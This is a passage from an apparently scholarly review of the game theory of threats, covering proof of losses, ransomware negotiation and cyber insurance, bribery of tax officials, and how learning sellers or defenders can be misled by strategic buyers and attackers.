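| Target's best case under any information | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |

Proof of ranges helps a target that has already received a threat but makes targets worse off overall. A target would therefore like threateners to believe that it will never prove anything, but once threatened, it would want to offer proof. It could avoid collecting the evidence, for example by not commissioning a report on how much harm an attack would do. The target's best case avoids this problem because the threatener expects no more than it would without any information.

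In this example, a quarter of the encounters end in harm without proof, while none do with proof of ranges. People who suffer when threats are carried out but do not pay the demands, such as hostages, might therefore prefer a system of proof even if it cost those who pay, such as their employers, more.

### When silence may mean having no proof

A threatener can safely draw conclusions from silence only if it knows that the target has proof. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Later work credits Dye with the explanation that investors cannot be sure whether a manager has any information to release. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

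The same doubt helps high-loss targets. If half of the low-loss targets in the two-value example have no proof, there are two silent targets with a loss of 100 for every silent target with a loss of 40. Their average loss is 80, and settlements are half of the believed loss, so each pays 40. A high-loss target pays 10 less than it would if everyone had proof. A low-loss target without proof pays twice what it would if it could document its loss.

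This gives high-loss targets a reason to seem disorganised. A company that admits to having no inventory of its data may be telling the truth, or it may have an inventory that shows how much it would lose. (The excuse fails if the criminals have already stolen the inventory.)

Proof of ranges still works when some targets have no proof. A target without proof could have any loss from 0 to 100, so the threatener's best demand from silent targets is 50. A target that has proof never gains by hiding it, because it already faces a demand of 50 or less.

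The cost of proof can also keep targets silent. If settlements are half the loss, a target that would lose 40 pays 20 after proving its loss. If the proof costs more than 20, the target would do better to refuse any demand and suffer the harm. A target has little reason to invest in proof before a threat if it expects this cost to fall only on honest low-loss targets.

The target may not know its own loss. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that unravelling breaks down when listeners are unsure how much the speaker knows. Its example is the testimony of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives were still unclear about ten years later. In the first hours after a ransomware attack, a company may not yet know which files it has lost. The criminals then learn less from its silence than they would after a week.

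### Proof that shows too much

Proof can also reveal something the target needs to hide. A company that shows its backups to prove it would lose little may also show attackers where to find them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this problem with an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's work on war.

Two countries dispute a territory, and country 1 makes an offer that country 2 can accept or reject. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and country 2 would win 20% of the time if its army is weak and 60% of the time if it is strong. A weak country 2 accepts any offer of at least 10, while a strong one accepts only offers of at least 50. If country 1 thinks country 2 has a one in three chance of being strong, it gets 70 on average by offering 10 and 50 by offering 50. So it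 offers 10, and war follows if country 2 is strong.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. After an inspection, country 1 would make an offer of 50 and then attack the weak point. Country 2 expects 50 from a war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

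Now suppose country 2 can disclose its secrets conditionally, by admitting inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 60 to a strong opponent and to leave the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 60 instead of 50, and country 1 gets 40 instead of the 30 it would expect from fighting a strong opponent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton represent such conditions as devices that each player chooses after learning its own type. A device determines the player's action and which other players may see its type, based on the devices the others have chosen. If everyone uses the agreed devices, all types become known and the players carry out the agreed plan. If one player uses a different device, the others reveal their types only to each other and punish that player.

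Their main result is that any feasible outcome, including one that wastes nothing, can be an equilibrium if each type of each player expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it in this way. Fey and Ramsay found that in bargaining without proof, a state that insists on peace has to give every type the terms it would give the strongest. The result avoids this limit because a weak country 2 that would like the strong country's terms cannot prove that it is strong.

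An efficient outcome is not necessarily good for the target. In the even-spread example, nothing would be wasted if every target proved its loss and paid all of it. A threatener could choose a device that carries out the harm unless the target's device proves the loss and pays it in full. The result also allows outcomes in which the target pays much less, and it does not determine which outcome the players will reach. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that players may fail to cooperate because they favour different efficient outcomes.

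The simplest devices work only with the exact devices the players agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton also design computer programs that can cooperate with differently written programs. Each program simulates the others to check whether they would disclose their information and follow the plan. To keep the simulations from continuing forever, each program sometimes cooperates without checking, at moments set by a shared random signal. A player can exploit this by using a different program, but if the signal triggers unconditional cooperation 1% of the time, the player gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

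The players must be able to prove their types, bind themselves to their devices, and verify that each other's devices will control what they do. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that this requires. They present the result as an ideal for agents without a trusted third party, although the players still need a random signal they all trust. Independently developed AI systems might also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

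Showing the program may reveal the secret it was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for a player's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, copies of the players could inspect each other inside a secure box. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another player's device had refused to disclose. If the box leaked, a threatener could learn the target's loss without promising anything in return.

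## Threateners who search for the target's values

A threatener that has broken into the target's computers can search them for evidence of what the target values, instead of relying on the proof the target chooses to show. Ransomware groups often do this before they set a ransom.

### What ransomware groups look for

*An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong et al., 2025) examines negotiation transcripts and the working methods of major ransomware groups. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) cites its finding that financial statements are among the first documents attackers look for. These show a company's assets and profits, and so roughly what it could pay. Attackers also estimate the revenue the company loses while its systems are down, which helps them judge what it would lose by refusing to pay. The more sophisticated groups look for a cyber insurance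 policy before they make a demand.

A company's insurance policy can raise or lower the ransom demand. Attackers use cover for ransoms to argue for a high price, because it suggests that the company can pay. Cover for lost business suggests that the company can afford to refuse.

Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright point out in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (2023) that a ransomware group may have millions of files to sort through, often in a foreign language. An outsider also cannot easily tell which files would damage the company if published. A search may therefore reveal more about what a company can pay than about how much it fears publication.

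### Two secrets in one attack

Many ransomware groups now copy a company's data before locking it, and threaten to publish the copy as well as withhold the key. The company often cannot tell whether the attackers have a copy, because they may have deleted the records that would show it. The attackers don't know how much the company would lose if the data were published. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright model an attack in which each side has one of these secrets.

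In the model, chance determines whether the attacker copied the data and whether the data is sensitive. The attacker then names a demand and may send evidence of the theft, such as a list of files. An attacker without the data can fake this evidence, but at a higher cost. The company can pay or refuse, but not haggle.

In their main example, recovering without the key costs the company 3, and paying a ransom brings legal and other costs of 1. A company that believes the attacker has no copy of the data will therefore pay up to 2. Publication would cost it a further 2 if the data is ordinary and 4 if it is sensitive, so a company that is sure its data was copied will pay up to 4 for ordinary data and 6 for sensitive data. The attacker copies the data half the time.

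If faking the evidence costs 6, only attackers with the data send evidence, so companies can believe it. An attacker with the data can demand 4, which every company pays, or 6, which only companies with sensitive data pay. If two thirds of companies have sensitive data, either demand brings in 4 on average. An attacker that knew which companies had sensitive data could demand 6 from them and 4 from the rest, collecting 5.33 on average.

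If faking costs only 0.9, attackers send evidence whether or not they have the data, so the company learns nothing from it. If even real evidence costs 5, nobody sends it. In both cases the company thinks there is a 50% chance of theft and will pay up to 3 or 4. The table shows the attacker's average gain across all attacks, including failed thefts, after subtracting the cost of evidence.

| Example from the 2023 model | Only attackers with the data send evidence | All attackers send evidence | Nobody sends evidence |
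|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies with sensitive data | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Attacker's gain, sensitivity known | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Attacker's gain, sensitivity secret | 2.95 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Fall | 18% | 23% | 20% |

Each column uses the share of companies with sensitive data at which the attacker loses most from not knowing whether a company has it. If nine companies in ten had sensitive data in the first case, the attacker would demand 6 and lose only about 5% from not knowing. Each of the three patterns has four versions, which differ in which companies pay, so the model has twelve equilibria of this kind.

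As in the two-value example, secrecy saves companies money only when the attacker chooses the lower demand. Meurs and colleagues still advise victims to keep the value of their data private, because lower profits give criminals less reason to attack.

They also suggest that better monitoring by companies would make thefts harder to fake. In the example, this helps the attackers. Suppose two thirds of companies have sensitive data and the cost of faking a theft rises from 0.9 to 6. Companies still lose 4 on average, but the attacker's average gain rises from 2.50 to 2.95, because attackers without the data no longer spend money on faking a theft.

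Attackers may also keep sending evidence from which companies learn nothing. In another example, theft is 90% likely, recovery costs 5, publishing ordinary data costs 1, and there are no legal costs. If attackers never send evidence, companies already expect a theft and will pay 5.9, so real evidence would add only 0.1. But if every attacker sends evidence, a company will assume that an attacker who sends none has no data, and will pay at most 5. If evidence costs between 0.1 and 0.9, either practice can persist.

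The model assumes that a company knows how much publication would cost it, even if it does not know whether the attacker has a copy of its files. Meurs and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when the company does not know which files were taken. An attacker who sends a sample of the stolen files can help the company work this out, and the model leaves out this drawback of sending a sample.

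### An insurance policy that attackers can read

Perdikakis studies attackers who know a company's loss but may not know about its insurance. Suppose the company would lose 100 by refusing to pay, and the attacker could sell the stolen data for 20. If the company has no insurance, the attacker demands 100 and the company pays.

Suppose an insurer promises the company 100 if it refuses and 20 towards a ransom if it pays. The company no longer loses anything by refusing, so it will pay no more than the 20 its insurer covers. An attacker who reads this policy will demand 20. In general, the most a company will pay is its loss from refusing, minus its cover for refusal, plus its cover for ransoms. If the policy covered 50 of a ransom and nothing else, the attacker could demand 150.

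Like the bet that Schelling's house buyer makes with a third party, the policy changes what the company would do, so the company has no need to lie. Whether the attack would cost 40 or 100, a company with full cover for refusal will pay only what its ransom cover provides, so the attacker no longer needs to know the company's loss and the company has no need to hide it. This depends on the policy covering everything. Many policies pay for lost sales, legal claims and help with recovery, but some damage to a company's reputation may be impossible to insure.

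Who benefits from the lower demand depends on the insurance market. Suppose one company in ten suffers a successful attack. Competing insurers would charge 2, their expected payout, while an uninsured company expects to lose 10. A monopolist could charge more than 10, since companies will pay extra to avoid the risk, leaving them no better off than without insurance. The attacker gets 20 instead of 100 in either market.

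### When the policy is hidden

Security specialists advise companies not to keep digital copies of their policies. If attackers cannot see a policy, the insurer cannot lower the ransom they demand by changing the policy's terms. Attackers then demand what they expect policies to cover, and insurers set coverage to match the demand they expect. For example, if everyone expects a ransom of 60, attackers demand 60 and insurers cover it. Any amount from 20 to 100 can persist this way.

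The range is narrower if the attacker might find the policy. If the chance of finding it is 50%, the highest ransom that can persist is 60, and if the chance is 75%, the highest is 40. It falls to 20 only if attackers always find the policy.

Companies facing a monopoly insurer nevertheless do better when policies are hidden. If attackers expect everyone to be insured and demand 60, an uninsured company also faces a demand of 60, instead of the 100 attackers would demand if they could see that it had no policy. This makes going without insurance less dangerous, so the monopolist has to charge less. The advantage should disappear if insurers compete, because premiums would follow the expected payout. A ransom of 60 would then mean a premium of 6, compared with 2 if attackers could read the policy and demanded 20.

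The results change again if companies are short of cash. Suppose a company can raise only 50 at short notice. Without an insurance market, attackers demand 50. If companies can buy insurance and hide their policies, attackers may expect ransom cover of 80 and demand that. Insured companies can pay, but an uninsured one cannot and loses 100. Being uninsured is now worse than before insurance existed, so a monopolist insurer can charge more, and even insured companies end up worse off.

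| Attacker could sell the data for 20, company would lose 100 | Ransom if the company has enough cash | Ransom if the company has only 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance market | 100 | 50 |
| Visible policies | 20 | 20 |
| Hidden policies | 20 to 100 | 20 to 100 |

Perdikakis therefore recommends limiting insurance cover for ransoms instead of banning it. The best limit would be the amount attackers could earn by selling the data, and in any case the limit should not exceed what companies could have paid without insurance.

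Hiding an insurance policy may stop attackers from learning that a company can pay, but it also stops them from learning that the company can afford to refuse. In the example, the company and its insurer together can lose up to 80 by hiding the policy. They might try to show attackers only the part that covers refusal, but attackers would wonder what was in the rest.

A false policy could also work if the company left it where attackers would find it, because attackers may trust a document more when they think nobody meant them to see it. If they knew that companies planted such documents, they would have less reason to trust one, and a company with a real policy would have trouble convincing attackers that it was real. Perdikakis assumes that attackers who see a policy know it is real.

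### Evidence from Dutch victims and public transcripts

In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and the end of 2022. The cases came from the Dutch police and an incident response firm, which helps victims deal with attacks. They also analysed 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups, collected by a public website.

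The paradox in the title is that victims paid more often when attackers opened with a high demand and then gave a discount than when they set a low, fixed price. This does not mean that asking a given company for more makes it more likely to pay. Attackers set low, fixed prices in cheap attacks on many victims, and negotiate when they expect a larger payment. The companies that reply to attackers who negotiate have also already decided that talking is worthwhile.

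Good backups made the clearest difference. Victims who could fully restore their files were much less likely to negotiate or pay. Backups that failed or only partly worked had no clear effect on either, compared with having none. Attackers also offered fewer discounts to victims with good backups, perhaps because few of these victims negotiated.

Companies with higher revenue were more likely to negotiate, but they received smaller discounts, relative to the opening demand, than otherwise similar companies. The researchers also write that these companies were more likely to be offered a discount, but their regression table shows no statistically significant effect. Revenue did not predict whether attackers opened negotiations, although a group that had read the companies' accounts could have used revenue to choose its targets.

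In the transcripts, no victim paid after exchanging ten messages or fewer. When the two sides exchanged more than 100 messages, attackers gave a discount in 86% of cases and nearly half of victims paid. The size of the discount did not predict payment once the researchers accounted for the number of messages. A large discount may only reflect an inflated opening demand, as with kidnappers.

The decision to pay may partly determine the number of messages, since a company that means to pay has more to discuss. In the Dutch cases, where the researchers measured how long negotiations lasted, longer talks made a discount more likely but payment less likely. This fits the theory of falling demands, in which those who would lose little hold out longest, though talks can also last longer because a company's directors cannot agree.

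An attacker also learns something about a victim who pays. Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, nine then received a further demand. After one company paid €10,000, the attacker claimed the price was per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Further demands were uncommon, probably because groups that want future victims to pay have a reputation to protect.

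### Insurance and selection

In the 2025 study, insurance had no clear effect on whether victims negotiated or paid, but insured victims received smaller discounts. *Ransomware Economics* (2023), by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, estimated the amounts paid in 382 of the same 481 cases, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

In the earlier study, 44% of insured victims paid, compared with 24% of uninsured ones. This gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences such as revenue, backups and whether the case came from the incident response firm. But among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much after the same adjustments.

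These results can both be true if insurance affects different companies in opposite ways. Suppose two companies face demands of 20 and two others face demands of 100. Without insurance, the first two pay and the others cannot afford to. With insurance, the first two refuse because their policies cover business interruption, while the others can now pay. Half the companies pay in both cases, but the average ransom paid rises from 20 to 100.

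The lack of a clear effect on payment is also only weak evidence that insurance doesn't affect it. The estimate in the 2023 study is consistent with insured victims' odds of paying being anywhere from a third to nearly twice those of uninsured victims. Insurers also often bring in incident response firms, whose clients were more likely to negotiate. If insurance leads to payment in this way, comparing only victims who had such help would miss part of the effect.

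The larger ransoms do not show that attackers had found the policies. Companies that depend heavily on their computers may be more likely both to buy insurance and to pay a lot to recover their files. A company may also bargain less hard when someone else is paying. Testing Perdikakis's theory would require knowing whether the attackers had seen a policy, which neither study records. Without cash limits, his model predicts that uninsured companies pay more, the opposite of what the Dutch figures show. With cash limits, the model can fit those figures, but so can the other explanations.

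Selection also affects the figures on backups. Only 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, but those 13 victims paid about €1.5 million on average, compared with about €51,000 for victims who paid and had no backups. This is weak evidence that backups raise ransoms, because small companies may be less likely to have backups, and a company that pays when it could restore its files probably has another strong reason, such as stolen data. Once Meurs and colleagues allowed for such differences, backups had no clear effect on the amount paid.

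Ransoms were about 4.4 times larger when data was stolen, according to the regression (5.5 in the paper's summary), but theft had no clear effect on whether victims paid. The researchers counted a theft as confirmed if network records showed it or if the data appeared on a site where criminals publish stolen files. Criminals mostly publish the data of victims who refuse to pay, so thefts from those who paid may have been harder to confirm. This would make theft seem less effective at getting victims to pay.

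All these figures leave out victims who told neither the police nor the incident response firm. Of the firm's 55 Dutch clients, 34 had reported the attack to the police. More than half of the firm's cases ended in payment, compared with about a fifth of those known only to the police. A study based only on police reports would therefore have underestimated how often companies pay.

### Agreeing on a ransom without disclosing values

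If victims fear that the attacker will use anything they disclose, the two sides may negotiate for a long time while the harm mounts. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation: Dynamics and Privacy-Preserving Mechanism Design*, propose a way to settle quickly without disclosing what the data is worth to the victim or the lowest ransom the attacker would accept. Each side enters its figure into a joint computation, which returns a ransom if the figures allow a deal. Zhang and colleagues designed the pricing rule so that each side does best on average by entering its true figure.

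The computation uses a technique called garbled circuits. One party prepares an encrypted version of the calculation, and the other carries it out without seeing the first party's figure. Neither has to trust an intermediary, and both learn only the result.

An attacker can learn something about the victim's valuation from the fact that a negotiation failed. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker learns nothing even then, but this is true only of the steps of the computation, not its result. Suppose, in the even-spread example, the attacker will accept no less than 30 and the rule finds an agreement whenever one is possible. If it finds none, the attacker learns that the loss is below 30, just as it would from a refused demand of 30. An earlier mechanism by Vakilinia and colleagues allows no agreement if the attacker's minimum is more than half the victim's valuation, so this attacker would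 learn from a failure only that the loss is below 60.

An agreed price can reveal more. If the rule set the price halfway between the two figures, an attacker who entered 30 and got a price of 50 would know that the victim had entered 70. A price that did not depend on the victim's figure would reveal only that the victim was willing to pay it, as agreeing to a single demand would.

An attacker could also learn more by running the computation repeatedly with false figures. If each run showed whether the victim's figure was above or below the attacker's, seven runs would be enough to find any whole number from 0 to 100. Victims who expected this would stop entering true figures. The two sides would therefore need to limit the number of runs in a way the attacker could not bypass.

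An attacker who can hold to a demand has little reason to take part in such a procedure. In the even-spread example, this attacker expects 25 from a demand of 50, and no procedure can give it more. An attacker who keeps lowering its demand may have more reason to take part. If there is a 10% chance of harm between demands and no limit on the number of demands, it expects only 12, and targets lose 18 on average. A single binding demand of 19 would give the attacker 15.4 and reduce the targets' average loss to 17.2, because fewer targets would be harmed while waiting.

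Both sides would gain only if a failed computation ended the negotiation. If the attacker could come back with a lower price, victims would wait for it as they do now, even if the figures were kept private. Privacy also cannot protect what attackers have already found by searching. An attacker with a good estimate of the victim's limit would do better to demand that amount directly, so the attackers most willing to use the system might be those who had learned least about the victim.

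Zhang and colleagues also assume that victims can rely on attackers' reputations for returning files. They suggest that authorities, insurers or a blockchain could record these reputations. Such a record would reduce the harm to companies already under attack, but by making payments quicker and safer, it could also make more attacks worth preparing.

### Firms that hide profits from officials

Firms also hide their resources from threateners who cannot search so freely. *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication* (Olimov, 2024) uses a survey of 429 firms that operated in Tajikistan between 2012 and 2014. More than 60% of them misreported their profits on tax statements by understating sales and overstating costs. One reason to do this is to pay less tax, but Olimov argues that firms also do it so that corrupt tax officials will demand smaller bribes.

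Olimov finds that total bribes rose with the profits firms reported, but finds no such relationship with the profits they hid. This suggests that officials based their demands on the profits they could see, since officials who could see hidden profits should have demanded more from firms that had more of them. Schelling thought a tax return was good evidence because of the penalties for lying on it. Such penalties did not stop most of these firms from hiding profits, yet officials still seem to have relied on the firms' statements.

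Officials who cannot see firms' profits may sort firms by holding up their paperwork until they pay. Olimov also finds evidence of this. Like falling demands, delay works only if waiting costs richer firms more.

Olimov also examines whether officials share what they learn. Some bribes are voluntary, such as a payment to the official who awards a government contract. Others are extorted, for example by a tax inspector whose approval every registered firm needs. A firm that pays for a contract shows that it has money, and the inspector could demand more if the official it paid told him. Olimov finds no sign that this happened. Similarly, a company might be able to pay one ransomware group without other groups finding out.

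The evidence is indirect. The survey recorded only each firm's total bribes, so Olimov separated voluntary from extorted payments using a model of how each should vary with profits. Firms may also have misstated their hidden profits in the survey, which could conceal a relationship between hidden profits and bribes even if officials knew more than the tax statements showed. Olimov does not claim that hiding profits caused bribes to fall.

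A ransomware group might find what these officials missed. An inspector sees the statement that the firm prepared for him, but a group that breaks into the firm's computers may find the real accounts. The group could then base its demand on the firm's true profits. It could also threaten to send the accounts to the tax authority, which would not work if the firm had reported its profits honestly.

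## Inferring values from the target's behaviour

A threatener that cannot search the target's files can still watch what the target does. If it makes several demands and the target answers honestly, each payment or refusal narrows the threatener's estimate of how much the target would lose if the threat were carried out. A target that knows the threatener is learning from its answers may have reason to answer differently.

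### Learning from honest answers

Suppose the target would lose 70 each time the threatener does the harm, and the threatener knows only that the loss is between 0 and 100. It demands 50, and the target pays. It then demands 75, halfway between 50 and 100, and the target refuses. The target pays 62.5 and 68.75 but refuses 71.875, so after five demands the threatener knows the loss is between 68.75 and 71.875. Each demand halves the remaining range, so ten demands reduce it to about 0.1.

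A shop that does not know what its customers will pay has a similar problem, except that it meets a different customer each time. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, Kleinberg and Leighton started the study of how sellers can learn prices from experience. Their seller has an unlimited supply of a good, such as a song, and each buyer wants at most one copy. They measure the seller's regret, which is the revenue it loses by not knowing the best fixed price from the start.

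*Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) reports Kleinberg and Leighton's result for buyers whose values are random draws from a distribution the seller does not know. With *T* buyers, total regret must grow at least as fast as √*T*, and their method comes close to this, with regret of order √(*T* log *T*). If regret grows as √*T*, then with a hundred times as many buyers, total regret is ten times as large and regret per buyer is a tenth as large.

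These buyers have no reason to lie, because each appears only once. In the same way, a ransomware group that varies its ransom from victim to victim learns what victims in general will pay, but not what the next victim would lose.

### Answering as if the loss were small

If the same target has to answer every demand, it can act as if its loss were 1 instead of 70. It then refuses demands of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.125 and 1.5625, and pays the seventh, which is about 0.8. It loses 420 over the six refusals, whereas an honest target would have lost about 391 over its first six demands. Lying therefore adds only about 29 to its losses, and from the seventh demand onwards it saves about 69 each time. The extra loss is small because refusing a demand instead of paying it adds only the difference between the target's loss and the demand.

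Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study this problem in online advertising, where one advertiser may buy thousands of spaces a day from the same seller. They point out that a standard learning method can look successful while the buyer is deceiving the seller. If the buyer accepts only very low prices, a very low price is the best one in hindsight, and a faster method reaches it sooner. They therefore compare the seller's revenue with what it would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price.

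Their simplest method starts at the highest possible price and lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal. It never raises the price after a purchase, so a buyer who accepts does not have to fear the ratchet effect. The seller announces the method in advance and keeps to it.

The table shows this method applied to a target with a loss of 70. The threatener makes 10,000 demands, starting at 100, and lowers the demand by about 1% after each refusal, the cut Amin and colleagues recommend for a series of this length. The target chooses when to start paying.

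| Weight the target puts on the next demand | Refusals before it pays | Demand it then pays each time | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest answers) | 36 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| 0.99 | 105 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 494 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A target that cares about the last demand as much as the first pays almost nothing. The threatener would earn far more by demanding 50 every time, whatever the target answers.

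### Why the target has to be impatient

A target that lies accepts a loss now for a gain later, so lying benefits it less if it discounts the future heavily. Amin and colleagues measure this by the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights the buyer puts on all the rounds. If each round's weight is 0.9 times the previous one, the horizon is at most 10 rounds however long the series lasts. If the factor is 0.99, the horizon is at most 100. For a buyer with a fixed value, they prove that the seller's regret is at most of the order of this horizon times √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. If the horizon stays at or below 10, the regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

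They also prove that, whatever method the seller uses, its total regret for at least one possible buyer value is no less than one twelfth of the highest possible value multiplied by the number of rounds in the buyer's horizon. If the buyer does not discount, its horizon is as long as the series, so the regret per round never falls to zero. The seller then does no better than if it treated each round as a separate sale. Learning can succeed only if the target discounts the future more than the threatener does, because the threatener must be more willing to wait for gains.

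In the two-value example, a threatener could use the target's impatience. Suppose it first makes a series of test demands of 90, and announces that it will later demand 40 if the target refuses all of them and 100 otherwise. A target with a loss of 100 loses 10 more by refusing a test than by paying it, but refusing them all saves it 60 on every later demand. If the target gives each demand 0.9 times the weight of the one before, nineteen tests are enough to make lying worse for it than paying, even if the later demands go on forever. After the tests, the threatener collects 70 on average, as much as if it had known the target's loss from the start.

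If the target does not discount, the threatener needs six tests for every later demand. It then averages about 48.6 per demand, less than the 50 it would get by always demanding 100.

Amin and colleagues use the same idea when the buyer's value changes from round to round. Their seller alternates between testing several prices and charging the one that did best. The seller tests for longer than it would need to with an honest buyer, because a long test makes lying expensive. This only works if a small change in price doesn't cause a large change in how often an honest buyer would accept.

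Advertisers may well be impatient enough, since an advertisement shown to someone the day after they looked at a product is worth much more than one shown a month later. Even so, Amin and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers in search auctions bid strategically and that this lowers the seller's revenue. A government that expects to face kidnappers for decades is probably more patient than a gang that needs money this month, so the gang should learn little from the government's refusals. A threatener also has to be able to repeat the harm, and a kidnapper cannot carry out nineteen tests on one hostage.

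The target may be the one that learns, for example by finding out through trial and error which demands it can safely refuse. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies the equivalent problem for bidders who learn from earlier rounds of an auction. It looks for learning methods that hold up against an auctioneer who designs the auction to earn more from those bidders.

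### Learning a follower's payoffs

A threatener may have choices besides the size of its demand, such as which asset to threaten. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a plan, and the other, the follower, sees the plan and responds. The plan can be random, such as guarding one door 60% of the time and another 40%. A committed threatener is a leader, and its target is a follower.

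Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala's *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* shows how a leader can find its best plan without knowing the follower's payoffs. The leader tries different plans and watches how the follower responds. The plans that draw the same response form a region, and the borders between regions are straight because the follower's average payoffs change in proportion to the probabilities in the plan. To find a border, the leader takes two plans from neighbouring regions, tries the plan halfway between them, and keeps halving the distance until it finds a point on the border. A few such points determine the whole border. Once the leader knows all the borders, it works out the best plan in each region and picks the best of these.

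Letchford and colleagues assume that the leader meets a new follower each time, or one that ignores the future, so no follower has a reason to mislead it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its example, a defender has one guard for two sites, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. An attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if it meets the guard. The table gives the defender's payoff first.

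| | Attacker goes to A | Attacker goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time. The attacker then expects 0.75 from attacking either site. The theory assumes that the attacker settles such ties in the defender's favour, so it attacks A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average. Suppose instead that the attacker always behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to guard each site half the time. The attacker attacks A and gets 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5.

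A cautious defender that knew nothing about the attacker would also guard each site half the time, because it would then lose no more than 0.5 on average wherever the attack came. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, the attacker has an optimal lie that leads the defender to the plan with the best worst case, which the defender could have worked out without any learning. The attacker usually does this by pretending to want whatever hurts the defender most. It has to keep up the pretence afterwards, so the defender never sees anything that distinguishes it from an attacker who really has those values.

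### The best lie in a threat

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends this to Stackelberg games in general. One of its examples has the same structure as a threat for money. Suppose the target owns 100 and would lose 90 of it by refusing. The threatener chooses how often it will take everything from a target that gives in. The table lists the threatener's payoff first, then what the target has left.

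| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener takes everything | 100, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Threatener takes nothing | 0, 100 | 0, 10 |

If the threatener takes everything 90% of the time, a target that gives in keeps 10 on average, as much as it would keep by refusing. A threatener who knows this gets 90. But if the target responds as if refusing would leave it with all 100, the threatener learns that the target will not accept any risk of losing money. The threatener's best plan is then to take nothing, and the target keeps 100.

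In general, the follower can make the leader learn any outcome that gives the leader at least as much as it could guarantee itself against every possible follower. It does this by responding as it wishes to the plan it wants the leader to choose, and responding to more tempting plans in the way that hurts the leader most. Invented responses might not fit any set of values, which could expose the lie. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always find false payoffs that lead to the same outcome, and that a computer can find the best ones efficiently. Usually the follower can also make its preferred outcome the leader's only best choice by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff.

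A threatener who demands money cannot guarantee itself anything, because the target can always refuse. So if the threatener believes the target's responses, the target's best lie can leave the threatener with nothing.

### Countermeasures

The leader can commit in advance to a rule for how it will treat each set of values the follower might display, rather than simply acting on what it has learned. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) uses rules of this kind. In the guard example, if the attacker seems to value both sites equally, the defender could guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who really valued them equally would go to B, so an impostor must also go to B. The impostor then gets 0.51 on average, less than the 0.75 it could get by being honest.

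The impostor might then act as if A were worth 1.1 and B were worth 1, and would still get about 1.43. The defender therefore needs a rule that covers every set of values the attacker might imitate. If the list of possible attackers is finite, Gan and colleagues' method finds the best rule efficiently, and no attacker gains by lying under that rule. Under any rule, the defender keeps some share of what it would have got from an honest attacker, and that share varies with the attacker. The best rule is the one that makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible.

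They also suggest a simpler rule for when the defender has no such list. When an attacker seems indifferent between several sites, the defender makes tiny random changes to the guard's schedule, so that the attacker must sometimes go to each site to keep acting on its apparent values. An honest attacker loses nothing by this, since it really is indifferent. In the example, the impostor would have to go to B half the time and would get 1 on average instead of 1.5. That is still more than 0.75, so here the rule makes lying less profitable but doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

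Gan and colleagues tested these rules on randomly generated games. The defender usually lost little by ignoring deception, but lost much more when the possible attackers always included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the others could then pose as that attacker. The best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. In Stackelberg games outside security, the best rule is much harder to compute, and Birmpas and colleagues leave countermeasures for later work.

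The nineteen tests of 90 also follow a rule of this kind. A threatener that knows the odds can defend itself even more simply by making a firm demand, such as 50 in the even-spread example, without trying to learn from the target's behaviour.

These results apply less well to threats in which each refusal does lasting damage. Gan and colleagues leave out what both sides lose while the leader is learning, because they expect the learned plan to stay in use for much longer. A company that has to let attackers destroy its files several times to establish a false reputation may not survive long enough to benefit from it. The follower also needs to know the leader's payoffs to work out the best lie, and a target rarely knows what the threatener stands to lose from a threat. Without knowing the payoffs, the target can still use the cruder lie of refusing every demand above a small amount.

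### What a target guards and pays for
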